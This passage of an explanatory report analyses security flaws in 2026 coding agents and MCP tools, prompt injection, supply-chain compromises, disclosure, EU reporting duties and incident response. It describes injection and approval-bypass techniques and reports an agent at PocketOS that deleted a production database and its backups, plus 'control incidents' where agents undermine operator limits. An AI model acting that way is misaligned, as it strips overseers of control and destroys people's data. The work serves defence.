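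Ranking products by number of advisories is just as risky. n8n is six years old and has had more than 570 releases, according to Cyber Security News, but it only recently adapted to agents, so some of its 57 advisories may have nothing to do with agents. Such a ranking also favors projects that fix flaws without announcing them. Anthropic, for example, fixed Plugin4Shell without publishing an advisory, so the flaw would not have added to Claude Code's total.

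A product with many users also attracts more researchers. Neelou and colleagues advise buyers to read a clean record as "unexamined, not safe". Their own scoring nevertheless penalises agents that researchers have examined. Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction* gives each of ten factors a base score from 0 to 4, then adds up to 2 points for published evidence of attacks, with a maximum of 5:

Attack surface = (sum of adjusted score × weight) ÷ 5 × 10

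Tool execution has a weight of 15%. If an agent's base score for it is 2, a published CVE with a CVSS score of 7 or more raises that to 4 and adds 0.6 to the agent's attack surface. An agent at 4.8 would move to 5.4, crossing the line at 5 that separates AIRQ's less exposed agents from its more exposed ones. The agent's software would not have changed, but a rival with the same flaw, still undiscovered, would now look safer. The extra points are still defensible for rating one agent, since a proven flaw is better evidence than a suspected one.

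Greater scrutiny could also explain part of the sixfold rise in Reco's monthly rate. There are more agents to examine than in 2023, and researchers can now use AI to search the agents' code. A product with many advisories may still be insecure. Comparing the quality of two products would require testing both in the same way, as Ananto and colleagues did, and then weighing the severity of the flaws found.

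### Demonstrations and attacks

Most of the flaws in these counts come from research. A demonstration shows that an attack can work, often on the researcher's own machine with planted data, whereas an attack in the wild has a victim who did not agree to take part. The WhatsApp experiments and Wiz's tests of GhostApproval were demonstrations. So were the commands OX ran on six production platforms, though they are stronger evidence because the platforms were real.

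One attack of this kind used postmark-mcp, an MCP server that began stealing data after an update. The attack didn't need a flaw in any agent, only users who installed the new version. Help Net Security gives no number of victims. Some malicious packages get CVE numbers and others don't, so a count of CVE records can miss attacks like this one.

The compromise of LiteLLM in March 2026 potentially affected far more people. Agent frameworks including CrewAI, DSPy and Microsoft GraphRAG use this package as a gateway to language models. On 24 March, attackers published two altered versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the main index of Python packages. The added code stole credentials and installed a backdoor, according to *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7* (Schaumann, 2026). The incident was separate from the STDIO vulnerability in LiteLLM on OX's list.

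The attackers reached LiteLLM through Trivy, Aqua Security's scanner. Integrity360's *When Security Scanners Become the Weapon* reports that an autonomous bot called hackerbot-claw stole a privileged token from Trivy's repository in late February. On 19 March, a group known as TeamPCP used access left over from that breach to distribute an altered version of Trivy. LiteLLM ran Trivy in its release process without pinning the version, so the altered copy was able to steal the token for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI.

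Help Net Security instead reports that the bot carried out the whole operation without human direction, and that the altered packages stayed up for three hours and were downloaded nearly 47,000 times. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), they were live for about 40 minutes, from 10:39 UTC, before PyPI quarantined them. LiteLLM has a reason to prefer the shorter time, but it worked with PyPI on the removal and gives an exact start, so its figure is probably more accurate. The download count doesn't show how many victims there were, because automated systems download packages too.

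LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* reports no signs of compromise in the last 20 versions, and the security firm Veria Labs also reviewed this result. The attack reached several frameworks through one shared component, as a flaw in an MCP development kit could. But it exploited a failure in how LiteLLM built and released its software, and did not require a model to follow a hidden instruction.

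There is less evidence that attackers have used the cross-vendor flaws of 2026. The accounts of GhostApproval, CoreBreak and Plugin4Shell cited earlier report no confirmed attacks, but some could have gone unnoticed or undisclosed.

Neelou and colleagues see a similar pattern across the field, with confirmed incidents concentrated in packages, marketplaces, connectors and the platforms agents run on, while most prompt-injection attacks that end in a harmful action are laboratory demonstrations. They mention a campaign of malicious skills with hundreds of thousands of installs and large thefts, and attackers actively exploiting a code-injection flaw in workflow software. They conclude that organisations should secure the supply chain first.

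The pattern may partly reflect what investigators can detect. A malicious package leaves a file that anyone can compare with the previous version. Many agents act under the user's identity, so after a prompt injection the log may show only that the user's own agent sent a message or changed a file. To recognise the attack, an investigator would also need a record of what the agent had read beforehand. The NSA lists missing audit logs among its concerns about MCP.

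## What should the makers of agents, protocols and tools do?

Fixing most of the cross-vendor flaws of 2026 requires a check in ordinary code, and often only one party has the information to make it. The harness can resolve a file path to its actual location. The publisher of a tool server knows which arguments its own code can handle safely. Only a protocol's maintainers can set rules for every client and server.

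| Flaw | Who can fix it | The fix |
|---|---|---|
| Writing through a misleading link | Agent maker | Resolve the path, then check, display and write to that same file |
| Installing code other than the pinned version | Agent maker | Read back the installed commit and stop if it is the wrong one |
| Running a tool call that no model made | Agent maker | Match each call and approval to the harness's own record |
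| Letting outsiders choose a start command | Maker of the product that launches the server | Let outside text select a server but never form part of a command |
| A tool that changes after approval | Agent maker, with help from the server's publisher | Ask again and show the change |
| Command injection or path traversal in a tool | Publisher of the tool server | Validate arguments and isolate the tool |
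| Forged or repeated messages | Protocol maintainers | Agree on a signature format with expiry times |
| Injected instructions | Nobody completely | Enforce limits outside the model |

### Checks for agent makers

To fix GhostApproval, the harness should look up the real path before showing the dialog and again immediately before writing, because someone could swap the link while the dialog is open. It should also refuse to write if the lookup fails, which Cursor did not do. Wiz points to similar flaws in older software, including package managers and containers, with CVE numbers going back to 2018, so agent makers had examples to learn from.

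The commit check that fixes Plugin4Shell has to run after every download, including background updates. A mismatch should stop the agent, because users may not see a warning from a background process. The check confirms only that the agent has the code a reviewer saw, so malicious code that the reviewer missed would still pass.

Among the fixes for CoreBreak, Vercel's single-use authorization is a good pattern to copy. According to The Hacker News, each authorization is tied to a single tool and its exact input, and expires quickly.

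A harness needs more protection if outsiders can alter its stored history. Vercel offers optional HMAC signatures for approvals. Each signature is computed from the message and a secret key, so nobody without the key can forge one. Vercel's software also revalidates the tool's input before resuming an interrupted task. A copied approval still has a valid signature, so approvals should also expire. None of these measures stops a call that the model itself made in response to an injected instruction.

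A product can keep outside text out of start commands by storing the permitted commands in a file that only administrators can edit. Products that have to let users add their own servers should treat adding a server as permission to run programs on the machine, and limit it to people who already have that permission.

One-click installation creates a similar problem on a user's own computer. A proposal from the Model Context Protocol project describes clients that ran embedded commands without review, and users who became comfortable running anything labelled an "MCP server". The project now requires clients to show the full command, which lets users see what will run but probably does less to change their habit of running anything with that label.

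When a tool changes, the client should ask for approval again. To detect changes, it should store a fingerprint of the tool's name, argument schema and description. But the fingerprint stays the same if only the code behind the tool changes, as in the postmark-mcp update. For a local server, the client can pin the package version and ask before changing it. The client has no access to a remote server's code, so it has to limit what it sends.

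If a publisher rewords its descriptions every week and the client asks again each time, users will learn to click through the dialogs. The client can't safely ignore small changes, because one added sentence may be an attack. Publishers should therefore save rewordings for numbered releases, and the dialog should highlight what is new.

### Tool servers and the protocol

The NSA recommends that developers check each argument against a schema and an expected range, and consider the setting in which the tool will use it. In its example, a tool that interprets mathematics takes a formula and a separate "context" parameter, which an attacker uses to make the tool read or write files. The formula and the answer may both look valid, so a developer who validated only the formula would miss the attack. The NSA also advises against forwarding parameters of unclear origin to other components.

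Some tools exist to run commands, and no validation can make their input harmless. The NSA recommends isolating these tools with operating system features such as AppContainers on Windows or SELinux on Linux. The server should have no access to files or internal networks it doesn't need. Publishers can also offer narrower permissions, so that an agent working on one GitHub repository can't open the user's other repositories.

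The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) published its own taxonomy of MCP threats in January (OASIS Open, *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Extensive Taxonomy for Model Context Protocol Security*, 2026). The threats in CoSAI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) include supply chain failures and insufficient logging. In a summary, the AI Alliance emphasises that the right controls depend on the deployment, because a server on one developer's laptop carries very different risks from a cloud server with many customers.

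Publishers can build that distinction into their software. A product meant for local use, like LangFlow, could refuse outside connections until someone sets up a login, so that the code enforces the developers' assumption.

Other improvements have to come from the protocol's maintainers. The NSA suggests signing MCP messages and adding expiry times and protection against replay. Part of this is adapted from a principle in OWASP's application security standard that a request should be valid only at a particular time and in a particular context. Clients and servers from different makers can verify each other's signatures only if they use the same format, which is a good reason to define one in the specification.

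Maintainers also have to plan for software that keeps using old features. The July 2026 version of MCP deprecated dynamic client registration, which lets a new client register itself. The MCP guidance warns that the associated confused-deputy attack still applies to some proxy servers, so the developers of those servers have to add the consent check themselves, whatever the new version recommends.

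### Why filters can't carry the whole defence

An agent with all these checks could still follow a stranger's instructions. One response is to filter what the agent reads. The NSA tells developers to treat every tool's output as untrusted and inspect it for injected prompts before passing it on. It also recommends simpler measures such as length limits and keyword scans. But it describes MCP-aware security proxies as limited and still maturing, and lists "fragile filtering capabilities" among the protocol's problems.

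Filtering is difficult partly because harmless documents also contain instructions. A set-up guide, for example, includes commands to run, and a filter may not be able to detect whether the user wanted the agent to run them. A strict filter will block useful guides, and loosening it will let some attacks through.

Attackers can also reword their text and try again. If a filter catches 95% of attempts and an attacker makes 20 independent ones, the probability that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64%. Real attempts aren't independent, since a filter that blocks one phrasing will often block similar ones. But an attacker who can buy the product can test phrasings on it in private.

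Filters are still useful against crude attacks. They work best as an extra layer in a system that limits the damage when they fail.

### Designs that limit an injected instruction

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) recommends "privilege minimization outside the generative model", which means ordinary code enforces the agent's permissions, so no text the model reads can change them.

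For the agent that summarises bug reports and emails the result to a colleague, the harness can set the recipient from the user's request before the agent opens any report, and reject every other address afterwards. A separate model with no tools can then read the reports and return a summary. Instructions hidden in a report could still distort the summary, but they couldn't make the agent send it to a stranger or open a private repository.

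This makes the agent less flexible. If a report mentions that another colleague has taken over the problem, the agent can't include that person without asking the user. A harness could also let the agent read without restriction, but block it from sending messages once it has read untrusted text. That would break up the lethal trifecta, but it would also stop this agent from finishing its task.

Maloyan and Namiot's experiments with isolation between MCP servers illustrate the trade-off between security and task completion. Compared with no isolation, asking users to approve each flow of data reduced task completion by 6.8 percentage points and the success rate of cross-server attacks by 29.6 points. Blocking all such flows reduced task completion by another 25.6 points, but attack success by only another 23.

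Approval was therefore the better choice in that test, provided users read the requests. Full blocking might still suit an agent that handles medical records, where one leak could do more harm than many unfinished tasks. The exact tradeoff may differ with current models. More recent tests by Bai and colleagues also suggest that harness design matters, but they didn't isolate which design choice was responsible.

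### Disclosing a flaw that competitors share

When a flaw affects several vendors, someone has to tell them all and agree on a publication date with them. The researchers who found the 2026 flaws contacted the vendors themselves. A neutral body, such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, can do this instead, which would be useful when the finder has a commercial link to one of the vendors, as Wiz has to Google.

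The coordinator normally asks for an embargo, an agreement to keep the flaw secret until a set date. This gives slower vendors time to write a fix. It also gives more time to any attacker who finds the flaw independently, so the date shouldn't depend on the last vendor being ready.

Wiz sent its GhostApproval reports one by one over three weeks. Anthropic had already rejected its report by the time Google, Cursor, Cognition and AWS received theirs. A vendor may take a report less seriously if the flaw appears to be an odd case in its own product. A coordinator could first test the products likely to share the flaw, then write to all the vendors on the same day, although the first vendor would hear about its flaw a little later.

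A vendor that patches a shared flaw early creates a different problem, because disclosing the fix can alert attackers to the flaw in other products. Cursor published its CVE record on 5 June, 33 days before Wiz's announcement, and the record's title mentions symbolic links. An attacker could have tried the same idea on Windsurf. Anthropic's unannounced fix for Plugin4Shell gave attackers less of a hint about Codex and Copilot, but it left Claude Code users unaware that they needed to update.

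A vendor should not hold back a finished fix, because that would leave its own users vulnerable for its competitors' benefit. It can release the fix immediately as an important security update and explain the flaw on the agreed date. But attackers can compare the old and new versions of the software to look for the flaw, so the coordinator may need to bring that date forward.

A vendor's refusal to patch shouldn't extend the embargo. After Google told AIR in August that it wouldn't patch Gemini CLI, further secrecy could no longer get that product's users a fix, though it could still help users of the other agents for a while. On the agreed date, the coordinator should publish the vendor's reasons and any steps users can take to protect themselves. The coordinator can withhold working attack code, as the CoreBreak researchers did.

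Under the European Commission's July 2026 guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must tell the component's maintainer, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The manufacturer should use the maintainer's established channels, particularly if early publication would increase the risk. It doesn't have to report the flaw if it can confirm that the maintainer already knows, or if the component no longer has a maintainer.

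This would work for a flaw in an MCP development kit, but it wouldn't have helped with Plugin4Shell, which involved no faulty component to report. A vendor that finds a flaw like Plugin4Shell in its own agent could instead tell a coordinator, who can ask competitors to check theirs.

### Who is responsible when the user has agreed?

In the GhostApproval dispute, Anthropic relied on the user's consent. Wiz calls that consent "formally present but substantively empty" when the dialog names the wrong file, but says it doesn't have a definitive answer on whether tools should protect users from deceptive projects.

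Anthropic's position is stronger than it looks. Developers regularly run the build scripts that come with a project, and a malicious project can put harmful code there without involving an agent. It is hard to protect someone who has decided to run a stranger's code. But people also use an agent to find out whether an unfamiliar project is safe, and they have to say whether they trust the project before they have any basis for deciding.

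The effort each party would need to prevent a problem is a reasonable basis for dividing responsibility. A harness can look up a path almost instantly, while a user would have to inspect every file in the project. The provider should therefore be responsible for what the dialog shows. If the dialog clearly shows that an edit will change a login file outside the project, and the harness waits for an answer, the user is responsible for the decision.

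Even if approval dialogs are accurate, people are likely to stop reading them when they appear forty times an hour. The provider chooses how often to ask. It could let the agent work freely inside a sandbox and ask for approval only when an action would affect something outside it.

EU law may weaken the argument from consent. *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), the Cyber Resilience Act, requires products to be secure when people use them in ways the maker can reasonably foresee. Addleshaw Goddard notes that this standard may differ from the level of risk a company is willing to accept. A regulator could decide that clicking "trust" on an unfamiliar project is foreseeable, even if the company excludes it from its threat model. The requirement applies only from 11 December 2027, so nobody has tested this argument yet.

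### Do the EU's new reporting duties cover agents?

The Act's reporting duties started earlier, on 11 September 2026. Manufacturers must now report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, they have 24 hours from learning of the problem to send an early warning, and 72 hours to send a full notification. For an exploited vulnerability, the final report is due no more than 14 days after a fix is available. For a severe incident, the deadline is one month. Jones Day (2026) adds that the duties cover products already on the market.

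Whether an agent falls under the Act depends largely on where its software runs. The answers below are inferences from the Regulation and the Commission's non-binding guidance.

| Product | Does the Act apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent installed on a computer, such as Claude Code or Cursor | Probably | The user obtains the software and runs it |
| Agent in a browser extension | Probably | The guidance treats extensions as locally installed software |
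| Agent available only on a website | Usually not | The software runs remotely |
| Hosted service such as Amazon Bedrock AgentCore | Usually not | A separate directive, 2022/2555, covers cloud services |
| Model service behind an installed agent | Probably, if the agent's maker developed it or had it developed | The agent can't perform its functions without it |
| Free MCP server that its author doesn't monetise | No | The author doesn't supply it commercially |

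The foundation that looks after MCP might count as an "open-source software steward", a category with lighter duties for organisations that support open-source software meant for commercial use.

A vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. Researchers' demonstrations don't qualify. On the available evidence, GhostApproval, CoreBreak and Plugin4Shell would therefore not have had to be reported, even if the reporting duty had applied all year.

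Under the guidance, reporting duties continue after a manufacturer stops supporting a product, according to Addleshaw Goddard. If Google learned that someone had exploited Plugin4Shell in Gemini CLI, it would probably have to send a warning within 24 hours, even though it has decided not to patch the flaw.

Prompt injection may also fall under the reporting duty. The European Union defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit. A tendency to follow hidden instructions is plausibly a susceptibility, so a manufacturer might have to report an attack that would never get a CVE number.

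The duty applies to each product separately. If a flaw comes from a third-party component, a manufacturer has to report it only if attackers have exploited it in the manufacturer's own product. The national response team that receives the report normally shares it with its counterparts in other countries where the product is available. In exceptional cases it can delay sharing it on security grounds, which has a similar purpose to an embargo. These teams may be the first to see that several agents have the same flaw, but only if they compare reports from different manufacturers.

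Reporting alone doesn't increase a company's liability, according to the text reproduced by Springlex (2024). Manufacturers do need to keep their own records of when they became aware of an exploited flaw, because the reporting platform doesn't yet record this, according to the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu.

The Act's broader security requirements will be harder for agent makers to interpret. Nannini and colleagues report that the Act's general technical standards cover familiar protections such as authentication and secure defaults but not prompt injection. The standards detailing the technical requirements are due on 30 October 2027, about six weeks before those requirements apply. A separate standard under the EU's AI Act should address attacks specific to AI, but a different committee is writing it, and no published document explains how the two sets of requirements relate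 to each other.

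## What should organisations that use agents do?

Organisations that use agents can't fix most of the agents' flaws themselves. They need a patch from the vendor, and some of the flaws disclosed in 2026 have none. Switching vendors may not help. For example, a company that left Gemini CLI for GitHub Copilot because of Plugin4Shell would have moved to another agent with the same unpatched flaw.

At Black Hat Asia, Ashkenazi and Tsukerman (2026) presented *Bad Vibes*, which covered command injection, file-system flaws and sandbox escapes in coding agents. In the subtitle, they claim 70 compromises "With The Same Bugs". Both work for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, and a subtitle is weak evidence for an exact number. But other researchers have found all three types of flaw in more than one vendor's agent.

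Organisations control how much each of their agents can access and how quickly staff can find an affected copy and switch it off. Most of the work on both has to happen before anyone announces a flaw.

### Before a disclosure

Two government documents cover most of the preparation: the NSA's paper on MCP, and the joint guidance that the NSA and five other Five Eyes agencies wrote, published by the Australian Signals Directorate. The joint guidance has more than 100 recommendations, according to a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq. Few companies will follow them all, so it makes sense to start with the measures that will help regardless of which flaw comes next.

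Organisations should start with an inventory, because they can't patch a copy they don't know about. The NSA wants it to list every MCP agent and tool with its version, patch history and known security problems. The joint guidance adds a registry in which each agent has its own cryptographic identity. Staff should regularly compare the registry with the agents that are running, and services should refuse any agent or key that isn't in it. Plugins are worth recording too, along with the host of each one's repository, because the danger from Plugin4Shell depended on the host.

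Employees also install MCP servers without asking. The NSA recommends regular network scans for servers that lack authentication or approval. These scans won't find local servers that communicate over STDIO, because those servers open no network port. To find them, the company has to read the agents' configuration files on each machine.

The inventory should also record who can revoke each credential. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* summarises an article, sponsored by the identity-security company BeyondTrust, that describes an October leak at OpenCode. OpenCode's hosted service held customers' keys for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other providers. The leak affected 1.4% of users, and some reported unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 in one night. Only the account holder can cancel such a key, through the company that issued it, and they may not know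 about the leak.

The NSA advises organisations to choose projects that are still maintained, since developers have abandoned many popular MCP servers. It also suggests keeping approved servers in an internal registry. The joint guidance calls for a list of permitted tools and their versions. Versions matter because an update can introduce malicious code, as happened with postmark-mcp. The list still relies on the agent to install what it specifies, and the four agents in Plugin4Shell did not check that they had done so.

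Narrow permissions limit the damage when those checks fail. The six agencies recommend giving an agent only the access its task needs, using credentials that expire when the job ends, and checking authorization at every request. A thief can't use an expired credential, but malicious code still running on the machine can steal the next one, so short-lived credentials work best when their permissions are also narrow.

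IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* describes what can happen without narrow permissions. In May, with no attacker involved, an agent at the software company PocketOS ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted a production database and its backups. The chief executive said the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without confirmation. If its credential hadn't allowed changes to the backups, they would have survived whatever the agent decided to do.

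Isolation and traffic controls also don't depend on the model's behaviour. The NSA recommends sandboxing tools and sending outbound traffic through a proxy that allows only specified addresses and access methods. It prefers local servers for private data. A proxy could stop a malicious plugin from sending files to an attacker's server. It would do less against the WhatsApp attack, because the data left through a service the user had to allow. Coding agents have a similar problem with GitHub, which they often need but which can also be used to send data out.

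The NSA recommends logging every tool and model call, with its exact parameters and the identities involved. The joint guidance adds that agents should have no write access to logs and that a person should review any request to delete them. It also notes that agents' logs are large and repetitive.

Using logs to investigate problems has more support than relying on them to detect problems. NIST (2026) drew on three workshops and a literature review to describe how organisations monitor AI systems after deployment. It found gaps, open questions and repeated calls for more guidance on methods such as field studies and incident monitoring.

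The two government documents overlap a good deal, but they differ in a few ways that affect what an adopter may do.

| Subject | Joint guidance | NSA paper on MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted tasks | Only low-risk and non-sensitive ones | Also covers high-stakes and production use |
| Human approval | Required before high-impact actions | Not among its nine recommendations |
| Expiry | Credentials expire when the job ends | Messages and signatures carry time limits |
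| Outbound traffic | A person reviews actions where an error would be costly, including network egress | A proxy filters connections |
| Unknown agents and servers | Staff compare the registry with what is running | Staff scan the network |

The joint guidance and the NSA paper differ most on which tasks are suitable for agents. Taken literally, the joint guidance rules out any agent that handles customer records. The NSA allows for sensitive data but wants the tools that touch it kept apart from public ones. The NSA paper makes no recommendation on human approval, but this probably isn't a disagreement, because it criticises MCP software that lets a trusted server gain new abilities without asking the user, and it refers readers to the joint guidance for general agent security.

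Many companies will find the stricter limit impractical, since an agent that can't access customer data is of little use to a sales team. The agencies advise caution because, they say, gaps in current evaluation methods make it "nearly impossible" to validate agent security reliably. A company that uses agents for more than low-risk tasks should at least follow their advice to expand an agent's access in stages and keep a way to reverse its actions.

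### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's Agents Rule of Two, published in October 2025, is a quick way to decide which permissions an agent shouldn't have together. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

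An agent that needs all three properties shouldn't act on its own. Meta requires either a person to approve its actions or another reliable check. The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta but is broader, because deleting a file counts under the third property even if no data leaves the company.

An agent with only two of the properties can still do harm. If it reads strangers' text and can send messages, an attacker might use it to send fraudulent offers in the company's name. The rule covers only a single session, but an agent's memory can carry a stranger's instruction into the next. A company can break the rule without noticing if one agent copies customers' emails into a ticket and a second agent, which can query the database and send mail, reads the ticket.

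The rule also does not protect against flaws that bypass the model. The code in a malicious plugin runs with the employee's access, regardless of what the agent's tools allow. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege.

There appears to be no published trial of the Rule of Two. The nearest evidence is Maloyan and Namiot's experiment with isolating MCP servers, which showed a similar trade-off between security and task completion. The reasoning behind the rule is still sound, because an agent can't use a permission it doesn't have, even if an attacker has manipulated the model.

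### One sales agent, three permissions

Suppose a wholesaler has an agent that reads customers' emails, looks up their orders in a sales database and sends replies. The agent has all three of Meta's properties. An email with hidden instructions could get it to look up other customers' orders and send them to a stranger. To prevent this, the wholesaler can remove any one of the three permissions.

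| Permission removed | What this prevents | What can still go wrong | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading customer email | Strangers can't reach the model by email | The database may contain text that customers typed, such as delivery notes | Staff have to read each email and put the question to the agent |
| Querying the sales database | The agent has no order records to leak | It may leak other customers' emails or promise a refund | It can answer only general questions |
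| Sending messages | The agent can't email data to anyone | An employee may send a misleading draft without noticing | Someone has to check and send every reply |

Removing the agent's ability to send emails is probably the least disruptive restriction, because the agent still does the research and writing. But the employee then has to check each draft. At 200 emails a day and one minute per draft, this takes more than three hours, and the employee may start skimming after the first fifty.

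The wholesaler could instead keep all three permissions and narrow each one. A small service outside the agent would match the sender's address to a customer and issue a short-lived, read-only token for that customer's records. The mail tool would send only to that customer's address on file. An injected instruction could then retrieve only the sender's own orders. If an attacker forged another customer's address, the reply would go to the real customer.

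This version can't help someone who writes from a new address, and it can't copy in a colleague. The database has to enforce the limit itself, because a flaw like those in CoreBreak could bypass a rule that exists only in the harness. The agent must also start each email with a fresh context and no shared memory, or one customer's data could end up in another's reply.

Meta's Rule of Two would still require supervision here, since the agent keeps all three properties. Yet it could leak far less than the original agent, which can look up any customer's orders and write to anyone. The rule is good for spotting dangerous combinations of properties, but it doesn't measure how much access each one involves.

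### When people stop reading approval prompts

Both Meta's exception and the joint guidance depend on a person reading what they approve. BeyondTrust's research, as summarised by Lebanon24, suggests how much time this could take. Over four weeks, coding agents asked to run about 1.28 million commands in response to about 132,000 requests, or nearly ten commands per request. If every command needed approval, a developer who made 30 requests a day would face about 290 prompts, which would take about 48 minutes at ten seconds each.

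BeyondTrust's figures support the objection that asking people to approve every command is unworkable, because they will either approve without reading or turn the prompts off. However, BeyondTrust sells identity security, and the figures don't show how many commands needed approval or how carefully anyone read them.

Letting the agent decide when to ask for approval reduces the load but brings back the original problem, because the agent can be misled. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* reports that researchers at the AI Now Institute misled the automatic approval modes of Claude Code and Codex into running malicious code. Under the joint guidance, system designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need a person's approval. The guidance recommends requiring approval where mistakes could do serious harm,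 such as before system resets and the deletion of critical records.

For the developer with 290 commands a day, a fixed rule might allow reading and testing inside a sandbox and require approval only for the 2% of commands that affect something outside it. That leaves about six prompts a day, which a person can plausibly read. Some actions should be blocked without a prompt. If an agent never needs to delete backups, its credential shouldn't permit it.

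### During a disclosure: Plugin4Shell

Plugin4Shell is a useful exercise because a firm using all four affected agents would have needed three different responses.

| Agent | Situation after the disclosure | What the firm should do |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in 2.1.179 | Update older copies, then check installed plugins |
| Codex | Fixed in 0.146.0 | Update older copies, then check installed plugins |
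| GitHub Copilot | No known fix by 27 September | Allow only plugins hosted on GitHub |
| Gemini CLI | Deprecated, with no patch planned | Remove the plugins at once, then retire the program |

The firm should first pause plugin updates, because a background update could install the wrong code without anyone clicking. If it runs its own marketplace, it should also stop moving pins to new commits. It must not pause updates to the agents themselves, which contain the fixes for Claude Code and Codex.

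With an inventory, the security team can see which machines to deal with first. A machine that has production credentials and plugins from a self-hosted Git server is more urgent than one with no plugins. The team should confirm the version on each machine, because an employee may have turned off updates or kept an old copy open.

Until there is a patch, Copilot users need to restrict which plugins they use. GitHub's naming rule protects plugins hosted there, as AIR acknowledges in Help Net Security. If an organisation depends on a plugin hosted elsewhere, it can copy the reviewed code into a GitHub repository that only its staff can change. This also takes the code out of the original owner's control, but staff then have to review and copy each update.

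GitHub's naming rule doesn't stop Gemini CLI's variant of the flaw. A firm could reduce the danger for a few days by using a repository it controls while developers move to another tool, but Gemini CLI will get no more patches, so it isn't worth defending for long. Google's suggested replacement, Antigravity, has no comparable way to pin plugin versions, so the firm would have to control them another way before switching.

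The patches and restrictions reduce future risk but don't show whether an attacker has already used the flaw. Staff should compare the commit in each installed plugin's folder with the approved one, because an updated agent may not recheck old installations. A match doesn't prove that the machine is clean, since the wrong code could have run before a later update replaced it. Proxy logs might show unexpected connections from the period when the wrong code was installed.

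The firm should treat a mismatch as a possible intrusion, even though a failed update could also cause one. Before rebuilding the computer, the firm should disconnect it, keep the disk and logs, and use a different machine to revoke every credential the employee's account could reach.

Revoking credentials can stop builds or take down a service that customers use. Saul (2026), who runs AWS's customer incident response team, recommends preparing a decision tree in advance that records what the company can isolate without breaking production and the consequences of doing nothing. For Plugin4Shell, the tree could name the person authorised to revoke the company's release token outside working hours.

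The firm should keep the incident open after Claude Code and Codex are up to date. The restriction on Copilot needs an owner and a review date, or someone may quietly lift it before Microsoft releases a fix.

### After an incident: the October 2026 practices

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in "super intelligence" training and evaluation. A recent executive order directs federal agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

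The agencies wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. CISA's description, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, mentions agents that have reduced safeguards and aren't yet public. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that the practices can also apply to organisations that deploy agents.

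They focus on a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that undermine its operator's limits. If an attacker directed the agent through prompt injection or a backdoored model, the agencies count its actions as instructed. An attack on the wholesaler's email agent and malicious code delivered through Plugin4Shell would therefore be ordinary cybersecurity incidents, not control incidents.

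BeyondTrust objects that investigators often can't tell at first why an agent acted. They may see only which identity it used and what it did. The objection is a good one, but it needn't delay the response, because the same steps apply in either case:

- **Evidence.** Keep timestamped logs that the agent can't alter, including tool calls that the harness rejected.
- **Shutdown.** Stop the affected agent, pause similar ones and revoke the credentials it accessed.
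- **Recovery.** Rebuild from versions known to be clean. Replay the incident to confirm that the new controls would have caught it, and restart only after testing the logs and permission limits.
- **Reporting.** Notify anyone whose systems the agent compromised and make any reports the law requires.

These steps can conflict. Wiping a machine immediately may stop the harm but destroys the evidence, while leaving it connected could let the harm continue. Cutting its network access and saving a copy before wiping it is usually a reasonable compromise. National Law Review adds that keeping detailed traces may conflict with privacy rules or a company's deletion schedule, so lawyers should agree on retention rules before an incident.

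In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga points out that the recommended monitoring covers the model, harness, host and network but omits identity records such as access grants and API tokens. An organisation often can't see inside a vendor's hosted agent, but it can check the logs of its own mail system or database to see what the agent did there.

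He also argues that common 90-day retention periods are too short. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach, which would leave six days to save the oldest records. Google took roughly four months to confirm a breach involving Gemini, by which time the oldest records would have been deleted. Six months of access logs would have covered both cases. The breached organisations were not running the agents involved, so the advice applies even to companies that deploy none.

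Control incidents may be rare. Lebanon24 reports that one laboratory disclosed six in 141,006 evaluations. That rate can't be applied to companies, because their agents have different permissions and tasks. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey cited by IT Brew, 65% of enterprises reported at least one harmful incident involving agents, but that figure covers a much broader range of problems.

### Questions for a vendor

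A company has the most influence over a vendor before signing a contract. The 2026 disclosures suggest asking about specific past problems, since almost any vendor can say it takes security seriously.

| Question | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| When researchers find a flaw in a competitor's agent, do you test yours and tell customers the result? | One vendor's fix doesn't protect another's users |
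| Do your release notes identify security fixes, and do you request CVE numbers? | Anthropic fixed Plugin4Shell without mentioning it in the release notes |
| How long will you patch this product, and how much notice will you give before you stop? | Google deprecated Gemini CLI without fixing it |
| Which attacks do you consider the customer's responsibility? | AWS leaves the Strands shortcut for developers to handle |
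| Does the agent verify plugin code after every update, whatever the host? | Copilot's protection may depend on GitHub's naming rule |
| Can our administrators set permissions and block plugins in a way that neither users nor the agent can change? | A restriction has to hold on every machine |
| Can we export logs of what the agent read, what it called and which calls you blocked? | Investigators need to see what influenced the agent |
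| How soon will you notify us of an incident, and will you share a timeline and transcripts? | Late notice can arrive after the logs have expired |
| Which third-party components does the product contain? | A flaw in a shared development kit may affect it |

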